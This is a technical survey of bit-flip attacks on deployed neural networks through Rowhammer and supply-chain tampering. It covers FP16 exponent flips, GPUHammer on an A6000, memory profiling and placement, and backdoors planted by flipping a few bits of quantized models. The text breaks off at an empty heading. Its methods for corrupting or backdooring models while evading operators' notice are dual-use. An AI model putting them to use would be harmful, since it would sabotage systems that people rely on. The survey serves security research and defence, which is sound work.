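# Degrading deployed neural networks by altering their weights: supply-chain tampering and memory faults

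## How a deployed network stores its weights, and where they can be changed

A trained neural network consists largely of stored numbers called weights, with tens of thousands in a small speech recogniser and billions in a large language model. The weights hold what the network learned, and they stay fixed while it is in use. Changing some of them changes the network's behaviour without altering its training data or the inputs that users send. In several image classifiers, changing one bit from 0 to 1 is enough to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.

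Attackers can alter a network's weights in memory or through the supply chain. An attacker whose program shares the machine running the network can flip bits in its memory by electrical disturbance, chiefly with a technique known as Rowhammer. In the supply chain, an attacker can edit the model file, or build a fault into the hardware, before the user receives it. Some researchers have flipped bits in real memory chips and watched a running model fail. Many others have simulated faults by changing bits in software. Experimenters can simulate a fault in any bit they choose, but a physical attack can't flip every bit, and much of the disagreement about how serious these attacks are stems from this difference.

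### From the training run to the GPU

A network is a stack of layers, each containing many units. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and adds another stored number called a bias. An activation function then transforms the result, for instance by replacing negative values with zero, before it is passed on. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the errors are acceptably few. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) explains that a system using the network loads all of these numbers into memory and normally leaves them constant. A corrupted weight is therefore used in computing every later answer. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) notes that a flip in a language model's cache, which stores intermediate results for text already processed, harms only the requests that share the damaged block.

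The training program first saves the weights to disk in a snapshot called a checkpoint. Developers who release a model then upload a file to a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face from which others download trained models. A common format for these files is Safetensors, which Hugging Face designed and gave to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. According to Docs.rs, a header in the file lists each tensor (an array of weights) with its number format, shape and position in the file, and the raw numbers follow. PyTorch's *Safetensors* overview states that the file holds no executable code, so loading it cannot run a stranger's program, whereas loading a file in the older pickle format could. This protection does not extend to the weights, so a Safetensors file with altered weights still loads normally.

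A model's weights often change for legitimate reasons between publication and use. Developers convert models from one file format to another, and *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that they worry about whether the converted model still behaves like the original. The paper recommends careful checks after conversion. Many developers also quantize the model, replacing each weight with a small integer, commonly of 8 or 4 bits, to save memory and time. After either step, the new file may not match the published one byte for byte, so a publisher's cryptographic signature on the original does not authenticate the new file.

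Quantization rarely covers every parameter. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that common software keeps biases as 32-bit numbers even when the weights have 8 bits, because a rounding error in a bias would shift every output it is added to. The official compressed files of the language models Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 likewise keep their normalization weights, which rescale the signal between layers, in floating point. An "8-bit network" therefore still contains a few numbers wider than 8 bits, which later attacks target specifically.

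According to *InstantInfer* (2026), a server starting a model usually copies the weights one tensor at a time from disk to main memory, and from there to the memory of the GPU, the processor that does most of the arithmetic. Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang timed this step in *Breaking the Ice* (2026) for vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. A model with 1.8 billion weights, which takes up about 3.6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, loaded in roughly half a second to a second. A model with 16 billion weights took nearly five seconds. Both times depended on the page cache, spare main memory where the operating system keeps recently read files so that the next program to open them need not wait for the disk. Some operators fill this cache deliberately. *DeepServe* (2025) describes serving machines with 1.5 terabytes of main memory, enough to preload ten models of 70 billion weights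 each.

A copy of the weights may sit in main memory long before the GPU receives its own. Whether a bit flip there affects the running model depends on the hardware. A separate GPU uses the copy in its own memory, so later damage to main memory doesn't affect it unless the weights are reloaded from a damaged cache. An integrated GPU, which shares a chip with the main processor, can read the weights directly from shared main memory. Wang, Roy and Fei exploited this in *BridgeHammer* (2026). They used the main processor of an Intel machine to flip bits, and the integrated GPU then computed with the altered weights.

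In *DeepHammer* (2020), Yao, Rakin and Fan observe that resetting the memory or rebooting the machine generally clears flipped bits. Restarting only the serving program may not clear them, because the operating system marks a cached page of a file as changed when software writes to it, and Rowhammer changes the page without any software write. Tol, Islam and colleagues found in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) that the system therefore keeps supplying the corrupted copy each time a program opens the file, while the copy on disk stays clean. This makes the attack hard to trace by inspecting the disk. However, *Understanding Rowhammer Attacks through the Lens of a Unified Reference Framework* (2019) showed that if a program later makes an ordinary change to the same cached page, the system saves the whole page to disk, including the flip. This probably matters little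 for models, since weight files seldom change after installation.

A restarted model ordinarily loads fresh weights into GPU memory. *Tangram* (2025) proposes leaving the weights there after a model instance shuts down, so that the next start is faster. A system built this way would also preserve any damage to those weights.

| Where the weights are | Who can change them | Effect of a restart |
|---|---|---|
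| Training checkpoint | The developer, or anyone who controls the training machines or storage | None; every later copy inherits the change |
| Published file on a model hub | The publisher, the hub, or a thief with the publisher's credentials | None; the change lasts until someone replaces the file |
| Converted or quantized file | Whoever runs the conversion | None |
| File on the server's disk | The operator, and any program with write permission | None |
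| Cached file in main memory | The operating system; a Rowhammer attacker on the same machine | The change survives a restart of the program, but not a reboot |
| Weights in GPU memory | The serving program; a Rowhammer attacker on the same GPU | The change normally disappears when clean weights load |

Some memory attacks can change more than single bits. The attack in *GPUBreach* (2026) corrupted the tables that control access to GPU memory, which let it read and write anywhere in that memory.

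### What one flipped bit does to a weight of 0.05

The harm a bit flip does depends first on how the machine encodes the weight. In 16-bit floating point (FP16), the machine stores a number as a figure between 1 and 2 multiplied by a power of two, so a weight of 0.05 becomes 1.6 × 2^-5. One bit records the sign, five record the exponent and ten record the fraction, here the .6. To avoid storing negative exponents, the format adds 15, so -5 becomes 10, or 01010 in binary.

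The leftmost of the five exponent bits counts for 16. If it flips from 0 to 1, the stored exponent rises from 10 to 26 and the true exponent from -5 to 11. This multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, taking it from 0.05 to 1.6 × 2^11, about 3,277. A flip in the last fraction bit would change the weight by only about 0.00003.

Nearly every weight in a trained network is open to this jump, because its top exponent bit is 0. That bit is 1 only if the stored exponent is at least 16. Subtracting the 15 then gives a true exponent of at least 1, and so a magnitude of at least 2, whereas Hong and colleagues note that most trained weights lie between -1 and 1. The result differs slightly for a weight of exactly zero, which becomes 2, and for one of magnitude between 1 and 2, which becomes the format's code for infinity or "not a number". Only a flip from 0 to 1 can cause the jump, because changing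 an exponent bit from 1 to 0 can only make the weight smaller.

Bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in machine learning, has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Setting its top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, so flipping that bit from 0 to 1 in a weight of 0.05 multiplies the weight by 2^128, to about 1.7 × 10^37. Ordinary 32-bit floating point also has eight exponent bits, so the same flip has the same effect.

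An 8-bit quantized network stores each weight as an integer multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.002, the weight 0.05 is stored as 25, or 00011001 in binary. *ROBBIN* (2026) describes an encoding in which the top bit counts as -128 and the other seven as 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. Flipping the top bit therefore changes the integer from 25 to 25 - 128 = -103, and the weight from 0.05 to -0.206.

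| Format | Stored bits for 0.05 | After the top exponent bit (or top integer bit) flips | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0 01010 1001100110 | 0 11010 1001100110 | about 3,277 |
| bfloat16 | 0 01111010 1001101 | 0 11111010 1001101 | about 1.7 × 10^37 |
| 8-bit integer, step 0.002 | 00011001 | 10011001 | -0.206 |

The integer format limits how far a single bit flip can move a weight. Tol and colleagues compute the step by dividing the largest weight by 127, so flipping the top bit, worth 128 steps, moves a weight by about the size of the largest one, whereas a flip in floating point can produce an enormous number. Still, *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that one well-chosen sign flip cut the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, by 99.4%.

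### Charge, refresh and Rowhammer

Main memory and GPU memory are both DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors, or cells, sit in rows, which are grouped into banks. To read anything, the chip activates a whole row, which copies its contents into a buffer that the bank's rows share. The cells leak charge, so the memory must refresh every row regularly, traditionally every 64 milliseconds and in current GPU memory every 32 milliseconds or less.

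Activating a row also disturbs its neighbours slightly. *RowHammer* (2019), a retrospective on the discovery, explains that repeatedly switching a row's voltage makes some cells in nearby rows leak charge much faster than others. If the switching continues long enough between two refreshes, these cells lose so much charge that their original values cannot be recovered. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker's program reads its own memory rapidly and repeatedly to change bits in a neighbouring row that belongs to someone else. File permissions and memory isolation between programs do not prevent this, because the attacker never writes to the victim's data.

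The discoverers tested 129 memory modules, activating one row every 55 nanoseconds for a 64-millisecond refresh interval, or more than a million times. According to *RowHammer* (2016), 139,000 activations were enough to cause errors in the weakest case, the errors were repeatable, and none appeared when activations came more than 500 nanoseconds apart. That spacing allows fewer than 128,000 activations per interval, which is below the 139,000 minimum. Newer chips have smaller cells and need fewer activations. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, cite thresholds of about 10,000 for DDR4, a later generation of main memory, and 4,800 for a type of memory made for phones. They measured about 12,300 on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU.

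A vulnerable cell normally flips in only one direction, because the disturbance drains its charge. The direction varies between cells, since charge represents 1 in some and 0 in others. Roughly half the weak cells are therefore useless to an attacker who needs to change a 0 to a 1, as with the exponent bit above.

Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, introduced in DDR4 chips, which detects rows that are accessed unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh before they lose their charge. It can track only a limited number of rows at once, and *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers have defeated it on DDR4, on GPU memory and on some chips of the newer DDR5 standard. A stricter scheme, described in *PuDHammer* (2025), entered the DDR5 standard in April 2024. It keeps a counter for every row and sends a signal that forces protective refreshes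 once a count reaches its limit. *GPUHammer* (August 2025) reported no known commercial system that had adopted it. Servers may also use an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can correct one flipped bit in a word and detect two.

Rowhammer is the main method in this literature because it needs only software. *BARE-AI* (2026) lists other methods, including disturbed supply voltages, electromagnetic pulses and lasers, which can also reach weights in the small memories on the processor chip.

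### Profiling, placement and flipping

Almost every attack of this kind assumes co-location, meaning that the attacker's program runs on the same machine or GPU as the victim's model. This can happen when cloud customers share hardware. A co-located attacker who wants to change a particular weight has three tasks.

The attacker first profiles the memory by hammering their own program's memory and recording which cells flip, and in which direction. This map is valid only for that set of chips, since even modules of the same make differ. Tol and colleagues took 94 minutes to profile 128 megabytes and found 381,962 flippable cells, or 0.036% of the total. Across 20 types of memory chip, the average ranged from about one to 109 flippable cells per 4-kilobyte page, the unit in which the operating system hands out memory. A low count may reflect the state of the attack as much as the quality of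 the chip. On the A6000 GPU, *GPUHammer* found the equivalent of 16 flips per gigabyte, and a year later *GPUThor* produced 114,488 per gigabyte on the same model. A reboot can also make the recorded directions wrong. Yao and colleagues noticed that the weak cells stayed where they were but often flipped in the opposite direction, because the memory controller encodes data with a random key chosen at startup.

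The attacker must next get the victim's data placed on a memory cell that will flip the right bit. The operating system or the GPU's memory manager decides which physical page each program receives, so the attacker has to influence that decision. Attackers have done this by exploiting the predictable way many memory managers reuse recently released memory. *GPUHammer* suggests that randomising or delaying reuse would make placement harder but use more memory.

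An attacker must place the weights on a memory page whose weak cells are in the right positions, so in practice they can count on flipping only one chosen bit per page. Tol and colleagues calculated the odds. A page holds 32,768 bits, and if 34 of them can flip, the chance that a given page has a weak cell at one required position is 34 in 32,768, or about one in a thousand. Their 128-megabyte sample also contained 32,768 pages, so a match was practically certain. With two required positions in the same page, the chance per page falls to about one in a million, and the chance of finding a suitable page in the sample falls to about 3%. With three, the chance of finding one in the sample is 0.003%.

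Researchers simulating attacks often ignored the limits on which bits can be flipped in real memory. Tol and colleagues tested an earlier method that plants hidden behaviour in an image classifier, ResNet-32, by flipping 210 bits. It worked on 89.66% of the test images in simulation, but all 210 bits lay in one page, and they could flip only one of them in real memory, which cut the success rate to 8.42%. Their redesigned attack, which used at most one bit per page, needed 95 flips and reached 89.58% with the flips they could make in their memory.

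In the last step, with the victim's page in position, the attacker hammers the neighbouring rows until the recorded bit flips, usually within minutes or less. Other weak cells in the page may flip as well. Yao and colleagues found that these extra flips can lessen the harm to the model, so precision matters even to an attacker who only wants to wreck it.

Hong and colleagues also considered a "blind" attacker, who doesn't control where the bit flips land and needs to know nothing about the model. To change a particular weight, an attacker usually needs to know the model's architecture and weights, which is called white-box access. Many services run publicly released models, so an attacker can get this information by downloading the same file.

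### What the attacker may want

An attacker's simplest aim is to make the model fail on everyone's ordinary inputs. Researchers report the loss of accuracy in two ways. One is the relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy before the attack. Hong and colleagues counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits caused a relative drop above 0.1, so that a model with 80% accuracy would fall below 72%. The other is whether accuracy falls to the level of random guessing, a harder target set by Yao and colleagues. That level is 0.1% on ImageNet (an image collection with a thousand categories), 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test and 50% on a yes-or-no task.

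These measures can diverge, which makes results hard to compare across papers. An ImageNet classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to guessing has a relative drop of nearly 1. One model that Abumandour and colleagues attacked decides whether a picture contains a person. If its accuracy falls from 85.4% to guessing, at 50%, its relative drop is only 0.41, although it is then just as useless as the ImageNet classifier.

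A second aim is to cause errors on chosen inputs while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour intact. In one simulated experiment, Hong and colleagues looked for single bit flips that made a classifier mislabel one particular image with a relative accuracy drop below 0.05. They found some, but fewer than the flips that did general damage.

The third is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. *TBT* (2019) was the first work to propose inserting one by flipping bits after a model had gone into service. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's answer, and by the model's clean accuracy, its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Tol and colleagues planted a backdoor in an 8-bit ResNet-20 by using Rowhammer to flip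 ten of its 2.2 million bits. The trigger worked on 92.67% of images, while clean accuracy fell from 91.78% to 89.04%. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang and colleagues averaged an 88.9% success rate and 86.3% clean accuracy over six model configurations. An operator who watches overall accuracy would quickly notice a fall to the level of guessing, but could attribute a loss of under three points to ordinary variation in the data.

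## One flipped bit in a floating-point weight: from the 2019 study to GPUHammer

Researchers were attacking neural networks by changing their parameters (weights and biases) before anyone had measured the effect of a single bit flip. In *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) proposed two such attacks to make an image classifier give wrong answers. They tested both only in software, on small networks that recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) or sort small colour photographs into ten categories (CIFAR-10).

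The single bias attack changes one number in a classifier. The classifier's last layer computes a score for each category, and the highest score determines the answer. Each score includes a bias, so an attacker who raises one category's bias far enough makes the classifier choose that category for every image. With ten equally common categories, accuracy would fall to 10%. The attacker needs to know little more than which bias belongs to which category. However, anyone who looks at the output will notice, and *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the attack as one for cases where stealth doesn't matter.

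An attacker can also target a bias in an earlier layer, according to *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021), if the change to the bias is severe and the network uses the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and passes positive values on unchanged. ReLU has no upper limit, so a huge positive value reaches the next layer intact, whereas a function such as the sigmoid, whose output never exceeds 1, would limit it first.

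The gradient descent attack is meant to make a network misclassify one chosen image without changing its other answers. The attacker calculates how strongly each weight affects the answer for that image, much as in training, and adjusts a selected set of weights. *SNIFF* (2020) compares this to a well-known method of fooling classifiers by altering the image, except that the attacker alters the network instead. According to *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Liu and colleagues searched one layer at a time and then compressed the set of changes, which still left about a thousand weights to alter.

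An attacker would need the complete model to do this calculation, and then a way to write chosen values into all those places. Liu and colleagues mentioned lasers and Rowhammer as possible means, but Rowhammer is poorly suited to this because a flip replaces a weight with whatever number the altered bits represent, and an attacker can count on only about one chosen flip per memory page. *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019) refined the method by looking for the smallest set of changes that leaves the other images' labels intact, but it also assumes an attacker who can set weights freely.

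### Flipping every bit of a small network

Neural networks tolerate many changes to their weights, so there was good reason to expect that one flipped bit would do nothing. Engineers routinely delete many of a network's weights to make it smaller, and accuracy declines only gradually. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment in which random errors corrupted 2,600 of a classifier's 2.5 million parameters and reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. But random errors mostly fall on bits that hardly matter, so such experiments measure the effect of an average error and provide little evidence about the worst one. For *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong and colleagues therefore flipped bits one at a time and measured the accuracy after each flip.

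The 2019 study examined 19 image classifiers, all with 32-bit floating-point weights. For the eight MNIST models, it tested every bit of every parameter. The smallest has 21,840 parameters, so this took 698,880 separate flips, each followed by a test on 10,000 images. Doing the same for VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, would have taken an estimated 942 days on the study's computing cluster. For the larger models, the study used shortcuts that the MNIST results seemed to justify. It tested each flip on a tenth of the images, skipped the bits that had proved harmless, and for ImageNet sampled 20,000 parameters per model, repeating the sampling five times.

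| Image collection | Models | Parameters per model | Bits flipped | Share of parameters with a damaging bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 21,840 to 85,670 | Every bit | 45–51% in seven models, 99% in one |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 197,726 to 14.7 million | Exponent bits | 41–47% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 25.6 million to 138 million | Top exponent bit, in a sample | 41–49% |

A bit counts as damaging here if flipping it reduces accuracy by more than 10% in relative terms. The ImageNet shares are probably slightly low, since a parameter might have a damaging bit other than the one tested.

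Hong and colleagues counted the damaging bit flips in five models, and all 1.56 million changed a 0 to a 1. This is expected, because only a 0-to-1 flip in the exponent enlarges a weight. The enlarged weight produces an enormous value in one unit, which outweighs everything else the network computes, so the final scores no longer depend on the picture.

### Why about half the weights

One flipped bit can make nearly any trained weight enormous, but only about half of the weights do damage when this happens. Hong and colleagues traced the difference to the sign of the weight. A unit receives mostly positive inputs from a preceding ReLU layer, so a huge negative weight gives it a huge negative sum, which its own ReLU turns into zero. The network loses that one unit and keeps working. A huge positive weight gives a huge positive sum, which ReLU passes on unchanged.

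Hong and colleagues checked this by training one MNIST model with PReLU, an activation function that, unlike ReLU, lets negative values through. The share of vulnerable parameters rose from 50.2% to 99.2%. In ordinary ReLU networks, negative weights were still vulnerable in the first and last layers. The last layer normally has no ReLU after it. For the first layer, they suggest that a corrupted weight acts much like a corrupted image.

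Other features of the design made little difference. Doubling the width of the layers did not change the share. Dropout and batch normalization, two training techniques that tend to keep weights small, lowered it by at most 6.3 percentage points. This makes sense because a smaller weight still has a 0 in its top exponent bit. InceptionV3 had the lowest share of the ImageNet models, 40.8%, but it contains extra classifiers that are used only during training. Without them, its share was 46.5%.

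Since the harm comes from extreme values, Hong and colleagues tried capping them. Replacing ReLU with ReLU6, which never outputs more than 6, cut the share of vulnerable parameters in a retrained MNIST model from 50.2% to 1.4% without reducing accuracy. The same replacement in AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, without retraining cut the share from 47.3% to 2.8% but lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 39.8%. Setting each layer's cap at the largest value it had produced on ordinary images preserved AlexNet's accuracy and left 5.3% of its parameters vulnerable. The same method left 12.1% of VGG16's parameters vulnerable, which is still millions of weights.

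The 2019 study also found no vulnerable parameters in an 8-bit quantized network for MNIST, although later attacks ruined the accuracy of larger quantized networks by carefully choosing which bits to flip.

### What the 2019 figures mean

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, who later carried out the attack on a real GPU, summarise *Terminal Brain Damage* as showing that one flip in the top exponent bit can reduce accuracy by up to 99%, and that almost half of all weights are susceptible to such attacks. Both figures are in the paper, but the 99% is the worst single result, while "almost half" is the share of weights whose corruption reduces the model's accuracy by more than a tenth.

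How accurate the later summary is depends on the model. In an appendix, Hong and colleagues count the vulnerable weights again under stricter criteria. For ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3, three of the five ImageNet classifiers, the share stays at about half even when they require a relative accuracy drop above 0.8, so the later summary is nearly accurate for those networks. In the other two ImageNet models and the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, the share shrinks as the required drop grows. In one MNIST model, about 40% of weights cause a drop above 0.5. According to the paper's abstract, most of the models have at least one weight whose corruption reduces accuracy by over 90%, but according to its introduction, all 19 do.

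Flips that make a network mislabel one chosen image are rarer, but an attacker would still have many to choose from. In the smallest MNIST model, 141 of the 21,840 parameters had a bit that, when flipped, made the model classify a chosen image of a 4 as a 6 with little loss of overall accuracy. In AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, the number of such parameters reached 8,000 for one pair of categories.

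### Surgical and blind attackers, in simulated memory

Hong and colleagues next asked whether Rowhammer could cause such a flip. They considered a cloud server where the attacker rents one virtual machine and the victim's classifier runs in another. Their "surgical" attacker can choose where in the victim's memory a bit flips, but their blind attacker cannot.

A surgical attacker who has the model can choose which weight to alter and so control how much harm to do. Without the model, the attacker's best course is to flip the top exponent bit of any weight. For VGG16 this would succeed 42.1% of the time, because that share of its weights is vulnerable there. The blind attacker hits a random one of a weight's 32 bits, so Hong and colleagues divide by 32 and put the chance at about 1.3% per flip. If flips land independently among the weights, about 52 of them give an even chance of serious damage.

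Hong and colleagues simulated the attack on the classifier in these experiments, using a published database of the cells that Rowhammer had flipped in 12 different sets of memory chips. They state that they first carried out all the steps on a physical machine, but decided that results from their own memory modules would be hard to generalise. The number of useful flips (0 to 1) ranged from 1,365 in the least susceptible set to 21,538 in the most susceptible.

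For the surgical attacker, the 2019 study counted how many rows of memory the attacker would have to hammer before finding a cell that could damage the model. The median was 64 rows, which would take about 13 seconds at the assumed 0.2 seconds per row. The best case was 4 rows (under one second) and the worst was 4,679 (16 minutes). These numbers were the same for all five ImageNet models. A memory page holds 1,024 four-byte weights, and every model had so many vulnerable weights that each of the 1,024 positions was bound to hold one in at least one page. Tol and colleagues needed to flip particular bits for their backdoor, but an attacker who only wants to wreck the model can use almost any weak cell that lines up with a top exponent bit.

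The surgical attacker also needs the victim's data to be stored in that cell. Hong and colleagues assumed that the host machine saves space by merging identical memory pages belonging to different customers, so an attacker with a copy of the same public model shares pages with the victim. If the host doesn't merge pages, the attacker would need another way to place the data there.

In a harsher test, the blind attack, Hong and colleagues ran VGG16 and let flips from the database fall anywhere in its process, on program code as well as weights, for up to 300 hammering attempts per run. They made 25 runs for each of the 12 sets of chips, and on average 15.6 of the 25 did serious damage. In the most susceptible set 24 runs did, and in the least susceptible only one, although the flip in that run produced a relative drop of 0.9992, among the worst in the experiment. The program crashed in only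 6 of the 300 runs, so a victim would usually be left with a model that kept running but performed badly. The simulation favoured the attacker in one respect, because it confined all flips to the victim's process. On a real machine, stray flips could also hit the operating system or the attacker's own program.

Keeping a model secret gives limited protection if it was built from a public one. Many developers build a classifier by taking a public model, keeping its early layers fixed and retraining the rest on their own images. Hong and colleagues did this with VGG16 for traffic signs and with ResNet50 for flowers, keeping the first ten layers fixed. All the vulnerable weights in the fixed layers of the public models were also vulnerable in the new ones, as were more than half of those in the retrained layers. An attacker who could guess which public model the victim started from would have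 a usable list of target weights without seeing the victim's model.

### Eight flips on an A6000

Before Lin and colleagues' *GPUHammer*, nobody had flipped bits in the memory of a discrete GPU. A GPU takes about four times as long to access its memory as a CPU takes to access its own. GPU memory also refreshes its rows more often, every 23 milliseconds on the card they used. A simple hammering program therefore can't drain enough charge from any cell to flip a bit before the next refresh. NVIDIA also doesn't disclose which addresses share a bank. Lin and colleagues worked out the layout from small differences in access time, and they raised the hammering rate almost sevenfold by running many threads at once.

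GPUHammer tested four memory banks on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a 48-gigabyte workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Hammering each bank took 30 hours. Each bank holds 128 megabytes, so the four made up about 1% of the card's memory. The hammering flipped eight bits, at least one in each bank tested and never two in the same row. Six went from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0.

Lin and colleagues tested four of the upward flips on five ImageNet classifiers, which ran on the GPU in PyTorch with weights in 16-bit floating point (FP16). They labelled each flip by its bank. For each flip and model, they made 50 attempts, moving the model's memory by a random distance each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the worst result.

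| Model | Accuracy before | D1: top exponent bit | D3: top exponent bit | B2: middle fraction bit | B1: lowest fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 56.64% | 56.66% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 0.12% | 72.20% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 80.24% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 77.20% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 0.10% | 69.84% | 69.88% |

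Flips D1 and D3 reduced every model's accuracy to about 0.1%, the score a network would get by guessing the same answer for every picture. Lin and colleagues report the result both as a loss of 56 to 80 percentage points and as a relative drop of 0.99, so the "80%" and "99%" in accounts of the paper describe the same experiment.

Flips B1 and B2 landed in the fraction (mantissa) and barely affected accuracy. Setting the lowest fraction bit adds at most 0.1% to a weight, and setting the bit that B2 struck adds at most about 6%. Even in the worst of 50 attempts, these flips lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points.

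### An attacker who never chooses a weight

Lin and colleagues took a memory cell that they knew would flip, let chance decide which weight lay on it, and tried again if the flip had little effect. They did not search for an important weight. This worked because every FP16 weight occupies two bytes and begins at an even address, so moving the model changes which weight lies on a given cell but not which bit of the weight the cell holds. The attacker needs a cell in the right position and has to know that the model uses 16-bit weights, but does not need a copy of the model or to calculate which weights matter.

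Hong and colleagues would call this a surgical attacker without knowledge of the model, aiming for the top exponent bit of any weight. Lin and colleagues plotted the damage from flip D1 against the number of attempts. The average relative drop over the five models was 20% after two attempts and above 99% after eight. One ruined model and four nearly undamaged ones would average 20%, so the curve probably reflects networks collapsing one after another rather than all declining gradually. Five models are too few to give a precise success rate for a single attempt. Hong and colleagues' shares don't give one either, because they come from 32-bit weights, where the same flip produces a far larger number.

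In the laboratory, fifty attempts took about half an hour per model, or roughly 36 seconds each, so eight took around five minutes. A real attack could be much slower, because the model moves only when the victim's program allocates memory again. If a service loads its model once and runs for weeks, the attacker gets only one placement in that time. In the experiment, Lin and colleagues controlled the victim as well.

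Finding a usable cell was also partly luck. D1 and D3 were both in the fourth bank, so an attacker who had stopped after three banks and 90 hours would have had five flips and no way to seriously degrade an FP16 model. The two upward flips that Lin and colleagues left out of the test were both at the lowest bit of a byte, which is always part of the fraction in an FP16 number.

### The conditions

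The attacker and the victim must share a GPU, and their data must lie in the same memory bank. Lin and colleagues assumed a time-shared GPU, on which a scheduler gives each user a turn. In the software they cite, a turn lasts 250 milliseconds by default. That is about ten refresh periods, long enough to flip a bit, and each user's data stays in memory during the other's turn. NVIDIA offers a mode that physically divides a GPU's memory between customers, and another, for confidential computing, that gives one customer the whole GPU. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that either mode would prevent this attack.

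The attacker needs no special privileges or physical access, only permission to run programs on the GPU, which cloud customers pay for. They also need time to profile the memory beforehand. Working out the layout took four hours per bank, before the 30 hours of hammering. Lin and colleagues profiled the memory with 47 of the card's 48 gigabytes allocated to their own program, and found that the layout stayed the same after restarts when they allocated that much again. An attacker could not allocate that much while a victim's model was loaded, so they would have to profile the memory first, on the same physical card that the victim later used.

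Placing the model's weights in vulnerable memory depended on the memory manager. The experiment used the RAPIDS Memory Manager, which NVIDIA endorses for machine learning and which reallocates freed memory immediately. NVIDIA's basic allocator waits longer before reusing memory, and Lin and colleagues left attacks on it for later work.

The attack worked only with error correction off, which would otherwise have repaired all eight flips. Error correction is off by default on this card because it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests.

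### Where no bits flipped

Lin and colleagues ran the same test on two other GPUs, covering four memory banks on each for 30 hours per bank, and saw no flips. One was an A100, a server GPU that uses HBM2e, a different kind of memory with chips stacked in layers. The other was a laptop RTX 3080, which uses GDDR6 memory like the A6000. They could not establish why neither showed flips. The laptop's chips may tolerate more hammering. The A100's memory may have a stronger built-in defence, and its chips have their own error correction, which could have repaired single flips before the researchers could detect them. On the project's website, GPUHammer, the researchers add temperature as a possible factor. They also explain that they tested so few cards because GPU memory is soldered in place, so each additional test requires buying another GPU.

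One vulnerable card out of three was weak evidence, since that A6000 might have been unusually susceptible. For *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 NVIDIA GPUs and found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable. Their stronger method produced an average of 129 flips per bank, where Lin and colleagues had found two. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues later flipped bits in three more models of the same generation, the A4000, A4500 and A5000. The A5000 had the most flips, about 378,000 per gigabyte.

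The A100 result has held up better. *GPUBreach*, published in May 2026, mentions no demonstrated attack on server GPUs with HBM, and *GPUThor* reports no flips on the HBM cards it tested or on cards with newer GDDR6 or the related GDDR6X. The physical evidence so far therefore concerns workstation GPUs, whereas data centres run many of their largest models on HBM cards. However, failing to flip bits with one method does not show that a chip is safe, since later methods found thousands of times as many flips on the A6000 without any change to the hardware.

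The remaining null result concerns 32-bit weights, the format that Hong and colleagues had studied. Lin and colleagues tried the attack on models in that format but could do no serious damage, because none of their eight cells lined up with the top exponent bit. That bit lies in the last of a 32-bit weight's four bytes. D1 and D3, which were so destructive to 16-bit weights, fell in the second byte, which holds part of the fraction. Lin and colleagues expected more profiling to turn up a suitable cell, and their later counts make that very likely. They went on to produce 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000. If those flips were spread evenly over bit positions, about one in 32, or some 3,600 per gigabyte, would fall on the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, and those that flip from 0 to 1 would be usable.

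Bfloat16 offers no such protection. Its top exponent bit is in the same position as in FP16, so the cells behind D1 and D3 would flip it too. Lin and colleagues report results only for FP16 and 32-bit weights, but the same mechanism would apply to a bfloat16 model.

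## Several chosen bits in an 8-bit network: DeepHammer

An 8-bit integer weight can't become enormous, so corrupting an arbitrary weight does little to a quantized network, though it was enough to ruin the floating-point models in GPUHammer. When Yao and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-20, a small classifier for CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy fell by less than 1%. In their early tests, 99% of single flips made no observable difference.

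To wreck such a network, an attacker has to choose which bits to flip, and usually has to flip several. Trying every combination is infeasible. ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, has about 93 million weight bits, and there are roughly 10^94 ways to pick 13 of them. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) instead calculated which bits to flip, using a method called progressive bit search. It found 13 flips that reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

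### Progressive bit search

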